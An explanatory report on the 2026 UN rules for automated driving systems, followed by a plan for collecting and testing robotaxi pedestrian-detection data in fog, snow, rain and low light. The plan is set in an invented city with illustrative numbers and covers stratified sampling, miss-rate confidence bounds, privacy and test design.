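On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted identical rules for automated driving systems under two treaties. The rules do not cover driver assistance, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, so they would not apply to Tesla's supervised FSD.

Under the 1958 treaty, the text is UN Regulation No. 185. More than half of the treaty's 62 parties voted, all in favour, but the vote did not bring the regulation into force. The United Nations (2026) sent the parties the draft on 30 July, and it becomes law after six months unless more than a fifth of them (at least 13) object. That is unlikely after a unanimous vote, but the regulation was still a draft in early December 2026. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a news agency report from June, predicted that the rules would take effect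 in about a month, which was too early given the six-month objection period. Once the regulation applies, approval in one participating country will count in the others.

According to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 treaty, under which the text is Global Technical Regulation No. 26. This treaty does not provide for mutual recognition, and its regulations bind manufacturers only through national law. Each party is expected to start adopting all or part of the text, or to explain in writing why it cannot, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

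*ADS* (2026), from the vehicle-rules website GlobalAutoRegs, summarises the main requirements as a safety management system, a safety case, monitoring after launch, and tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads. WAM adds that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human. Neither summary mentions a minimum amount of data. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the first versions leave out a common vocabulary for describing the ODD. Until the UN adds one, an authority could receive "light rain" from one company and "up to 4 mm per hour" from another. ISO 34503 could provide that vocabulary if companies agreed to use it.

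China has its own mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026. It applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### A plan for an invented city

The city, cars and error rates in the following plan are invented for illustration. A real company would use its own measurements.

Suppose a company wants to run robotaxis in a port city in northern Europe. Its 20 test cars together drive 60,000 hours a year, on the same streets and at the same hours as the planned service. The company chooses four conditions.

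| Condition | Definition | Share of driving hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | Visibility of 50 to 200 m | 1% |
| Snow | Falling snow with visibility under 1 km, or snow covering the lane markings | 4% |
| Heavy rain | At least 4 mm per hour | 1% |
| Low light | Under 20 lux, with none of the above | 25% |

Each recording must belong to only one condition, or the company would count some driving twice when it calculates an overall error rate. A foggy night therefore counts as fog, though the recording keeps its light reading. Nobody drives when visibility is below 50 metres, so the company can't claim its cars are safe in those conditions.

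Crossing the four conditions with jaywalking and cut-ins gives eight strata, cells of the dataset that the company collects and scores separately. Assume that a car meets one jaywalker every 20 hours in each condition, and one cut-in that requires braking at 4 m/s² or more every 100 hours. The company then ranks the strata with a simple score:

score = encounters × share the system gets wrong × severity

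A mistake has a severity of 10 if it endangers a pedestrian and 2 if it endangers people inside cars.

| Stratum | Encounters per 100,000 hours of service | Current error | Score | Main source of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaywalking, low light | 1,250 | 4% | 500 | Mining |
| Jaywalking, snow | 200 | 8% | 160 | Road collection |
| Jaywalking, fog | 50 | 15% | 75 | Road collection |
| Jaywalking, heavy rain | 50 | 6% | 30 | Road collection |
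| Cut-in, low light | 250 | 2% | 10 | Mining |
| Cut-in, snow | 40 | 10% | 8 | Test track |
| Cut-in, fog | 10 | 10% | 2 | Synthesis |
| Cut-in, heavy rain | 10 | 5% | 1 | Test track |

Jaywalking in low light ranks first by a wide margin, in line with the large share of pedestrian deaths that happen after dark. Fog ranks third because it is rare, but a single encounter in fog is almost four times as likely to result in an error as one in low light. The company can reasonably use the score to decide where to spend its collection budget, but the error rate per encounter is a better guide to whether the service should run in fog.

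The ranking is least certain where data are scarcest. If the 15% error in fog came from three mistakes in 20 encounters, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 38%, and fog could rank second or fourth. The company should therefore run a small test in each rare stratum before spending much on any of them. Public datasets such as Seeing Through Fog could supply some of the test data, although its sensors differ from the company's. Yoo and colleagues argue that researchers should use failures on existing datasets to decide what to collect next, but rarely do.

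#### Where each stratum's data would come from

On their normal schedule, the test cars would encounter about 750 jaywalkers a year in low light. The company only has to find them in its recordings, so it mines the recordings and checks random samples for people the search missed.

On the normal schedule, the cars would meet only about 30 jaywalkers in fog. The city has fog for about 88 hours a year. Even if all 20 cars drove in all of those hours, they would log about 1,750 hours and meet 88 jaywalkers. Collecting more in one year would take extra cars or a second foggy city. The same calculation gives 350 jaywalkers in snow and 88 in heavy rain. These are upper limits, since some fog comes before dawn, when few people are out.

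Whenever the company sends cars out because of the weather, it marks the recordings. Analysts leave those recordings out when they estimate how common each condition is, because including them would make fog seem three times as common as it is.

Dangerous cut-ins on snow are too rare to wait for, so engineers reproduce them on a closed track. Cut-ins in fog score so low that simulation is enough at first, with a few track runs to check it. Synthetic fog, rain and snow can also add to the training data for the jaywalking strata, but tests for those strata use only real encounters.

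### Measurements and labels

Every recording needs the visibility in metres, the rainfall in millimetres per hour, the illuminance (the light falling on a surface) in lux, and the road state (dry, wet, standing water, slush, packed snow or ice).

A car's motion through rain distorts the reading of an ordinary gauge on its roof, so the company should calibrate its sensors against fixed gauges around the city. A light meter on the car measures the light at the car, but a pedestrian 40 metres ahead may be standing in the dark between two street lamps, so annotators should also record whether the person is under a lamp, in headlights or in neither.

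For each jaywalker, annotators label the whole encounter, starting with the first trace of the person in any sensor. They note when the person steps into the road and whether there is a marked crossing. For cut-ins, they record the gap, the closing speed and the moment the other car crosses the lane marking. As in ACDC, they mark anything a person couldn't identify from the camera image alone. They then use lidar, thermal images and later frames to identify it.

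Two people independently label every test encounter, and a third settles disagreements. None of them sees the detector's output, because someone who starts from its boxes is likely to overlook the pedestrians the detector missed.

The company also has to define a miss before it looks at the results. A fair definition is that the system has not detected the pedestrian by the last point at which the car could still stop. At 40 km/h with a half-second delay, that point is 21 metres from the pedestrian on a wet road, with braking at 4 m/s², and 36 metres on packed snow, with braking at 2 m/s². A detection at 25 metres is therefore early enough on a wet road but too late on snow, so nobody could score it correctly without a record of the road state.

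### Consent and privacy

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), video in which someone could recognise a person is personal data. The company cannot ask every passer-by for consent, so it would usually rely on its legitimate interest in recording the streets, which it has to weigh against the interests of the people recorded. Because it monitors public places systematically and on a large scale, it must also assess the risks to their privacy before it starts.

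The cars would carry a notice with contact details, and the company would delete ordinary footage after a short, fixed period. It would blur faces and number plates in anything it shared. Blurring can hide where a pedestrian is looking, so the company could keep a small set of unblurred test recordings that only a few employees can open. The software has to detect faces before it can blur them, and it will miss some in darkness and fog, so people should check recordings made in those conditions before release.

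Drivers, and any actors in track tests, can give real consent. But employees may find it hard to refuse their employer, so drivers who don't want a camera in the cabin, or don't want to drive in fog, should be offered other work.

### Keeping test places and days apart

The company separates its training and test recordings by place and by day. If the same street appears in both sets, a network can score well by learning that street's background. Recordings from the same day may also show the same fog bank, roadworks and even pedestrians.

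Choosing the test districts and test days after the drives wastes data. Suppose the company reserves a fifth of its districts and a fifth of its days for testing. Only 4% of the recordings come from a test district on a test day, and 64% come from a training district on a training day. The other 32% come from a test district on a training day or a training district on a test day, so they can't be used for training or testing.

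Planning the drives in advance avoids most of this waste. When fog is forecast, the company randomly assigns the episode to training or testing and sends every car to the matching districts. It treats a fog bank that lasts past midnight as one episode. The test districts should include part of the centre, the port and a suburb, so that they resemble the whole service area. When the company mines older recordings, engineers can still use the mixed 32% to help choose settings.

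### What 300 encounters without a miss can prove

If a detector misses a fraction *p* of pedestrians in fog, the chance that it detects all of *n* independent pedestrians is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 300 pedestrians and a miss rate of 1%, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A company that sees no misses in 300 encounters can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that the true miss rate is below about 1%. For *n* encounters with no misses, the limit is roughly 3/*n*.

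In this city the company can reach 300 test encounters in only one of the jaywalking strata and still have plenty left for training.

| Jaywalking in | Encounters in a year | For testing | For training | Upper limit on the miss rate if the test has no misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low light | 750 | 300 | 450 | 1% |
| Snow | 350 | 150 | 200 | 2% |
| Fog | 88 | 60 | 28 | 5% |
| Heavy rain | 88 | 60 | 28 | 5% |

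After a year of sending every car into the fog, the company could claim at best that its detector misses fewer than 5% of jaywalkers there. The test would still show whether a new version is much better, because a detector with the current 15% error rate would be expected to miss nine of the 60.

A detector with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing a test that requires 300 encounters without a miss. If the test allows one miss, the company needs about 470 encounters in total to make the same 1% claim. It has to choose the larger number before the test begins, because adding encounters until the result looks good can eventually let through a detector that isn't good enough.

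The calculation also assumes that the encounters are independent. Frames from one drive are not, because successive frames show the same person in the same fog. Three hundred frames might show only three people, and detecting all three would rule out only miss rates above 63%.

Different people on the same drive are not fully independent either, because they share the fog, the route and any dirt on the lens. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective number of encounters:

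effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here *m* is the number of encounters in each fog episode, and *ρ* measures how similar the results are within an episode, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If the 60 encounters come from 15 episodes with four in each, and *ρ* is 0.2, they are equivalent to about 37 independent encounters. The limit then rises from 5% to about 8%. Sixty pedestrian encounters spread over 15 fog episodes are therefore much better evidence than 60 from one long episode.

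### One overall rate can hide the fog

Because the company deliberately collects extra fog, a detector's average performance on the test set does not represent its performance in ordinary driving. Suppose clear air and fog are the only conditions, and a detector misses 2% of pedestrians in clear air and 15% in fog.

| | Calculation | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Test set that is 20% fog | 0.80 × 2% + 0.20 × 15% | 4.6% |
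| Driving that is 1% fog | 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 15% | 2.13% |

The detector is the same in both rows. The 4.6% depends on how much fog the company chose to include, so a foggier winter would change it. The 2.13% estimates how often the detector would miss someone in service. But as long as fog stayed rare, that figure would barely rise above 2%, however badly the detector did in fog.

An average can also change which of two detectors looks better. Suppose a second one misses 2.5% of pedestrians in clear air but only 5% in fog. Its overall miss rate is lower than the first detector's on the test set (3.0% against 4.6%) but higher in ordinary driving (about 2.5% against 2.1%). The company can only see this trade-off if it reports clear air and fog separately. It should publish the error, the number of encounters and the uncertainty for every stratum, and weight by exposure only when someone needs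 an overall rate.

The weights also need checking, because a miss rate is calculated per pedestrian. The right weight for fog is therefore its share of encounters with pedestrians, not its share of hours. If fog makes up 1% of the hours and people walk half as much in it, it accounts for only about 0.5% of the encounters.

### Hazards that are not on the list

A plan built from strata covers only the hazards that someone thought to include. This one includes fog and jaywalking, but not a flooded underpass, a street covered in fallen leaves or a snowplough throwing up a white cloud. In July, NHTSA asked Tesla to describe any reduced visibility that its system cannot recognise, and no company could be sure that its answer to such a question was complete.

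Driving on the normal schedule helps, because nobody chooses those recordings for what they contain. The company can also estimate how much it has yet to see. Suppose test drivers had to take control 200 times for reasons not on the list, and 30 of those reasons occurred only once. Good–Turing estimation puts the chance that the next such takeover will have a new cause at about 30 in 200, or 15%. If that share falls as the cars drive more, the list is becoming more complete. The estimate depends on how finely the engineers sort the causes, and it includes only problems that a driver noticed.

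The search continues after launch through monitoring. The EU regulation requires manufacturers to report on safety in service, and cars must log events such as emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions and safe stops. Each entry must include the event, its reason, date, time and position, and the software version, but it need not include visibility, rainfall or images. The company would have to store those as well to find out whether its failures cluster in fog. A car that narrowly misses a pedestrian it failed to detect has no event to log. The company would find some of these near misses by auditing random recordings, using lidar and thermal data as well as video.

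Monitoring raises an ethical problem because the company finds some hazards only after they have endangered the public. The company can reduce this danger by starting with few cars, low speeds and mild weather, and by suspending service in any condition where it finds a serious new problem.

### Too many cells for any budget

Eight strata are manageable only because the plan leaves out most of what varies. A more complete list might have four levels each of visibility, precipitation and road state, and three each of light, behaviour and road type, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 1,728 combinations. At 300 encounters per combination, the company would need over half a million encounters.

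Pairwise coverage checks such a list with fewer scenarios. Engineers choose scenarios so that every pair of values, such as dense fog and jaywalking or packed snow and darkness, appears together at least once. Each scenario here combines six values and therefore covers 15 pairs, so about 20 well-chosen scenarios are enough. Engineers could run them all on a track or in a simulator in a few days.

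Pairwise testing comes from software, where many faults appear whenever a particular setting or pair of settings is used. It is less reliable for a detector, which may detect a pedestrian despite any two of fog, darkness and a dark coat but fail when all three weaken the image. Pairwise tests also run each combination only once or a few times, so they can reveal a failure but cannot measure how often it happens. The company should add by hand the three-way combinations that its crash data and physics suggest are dangerous, starting with a jaywalker in fog at night.

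The severity ranking shows which of the remaining cells need hundreds of encounters. In this plan, the three highest-scoring strata account for 94% of the total score, so most of the money should go there. That figure depends on the invented severities and error rates. A company that underestimated the danger of cut-ins on snow would spend too little on them and might not find out until its first winter in service. Companies should therefore keep a small test in every stratum and recalculate the ranking after each season.
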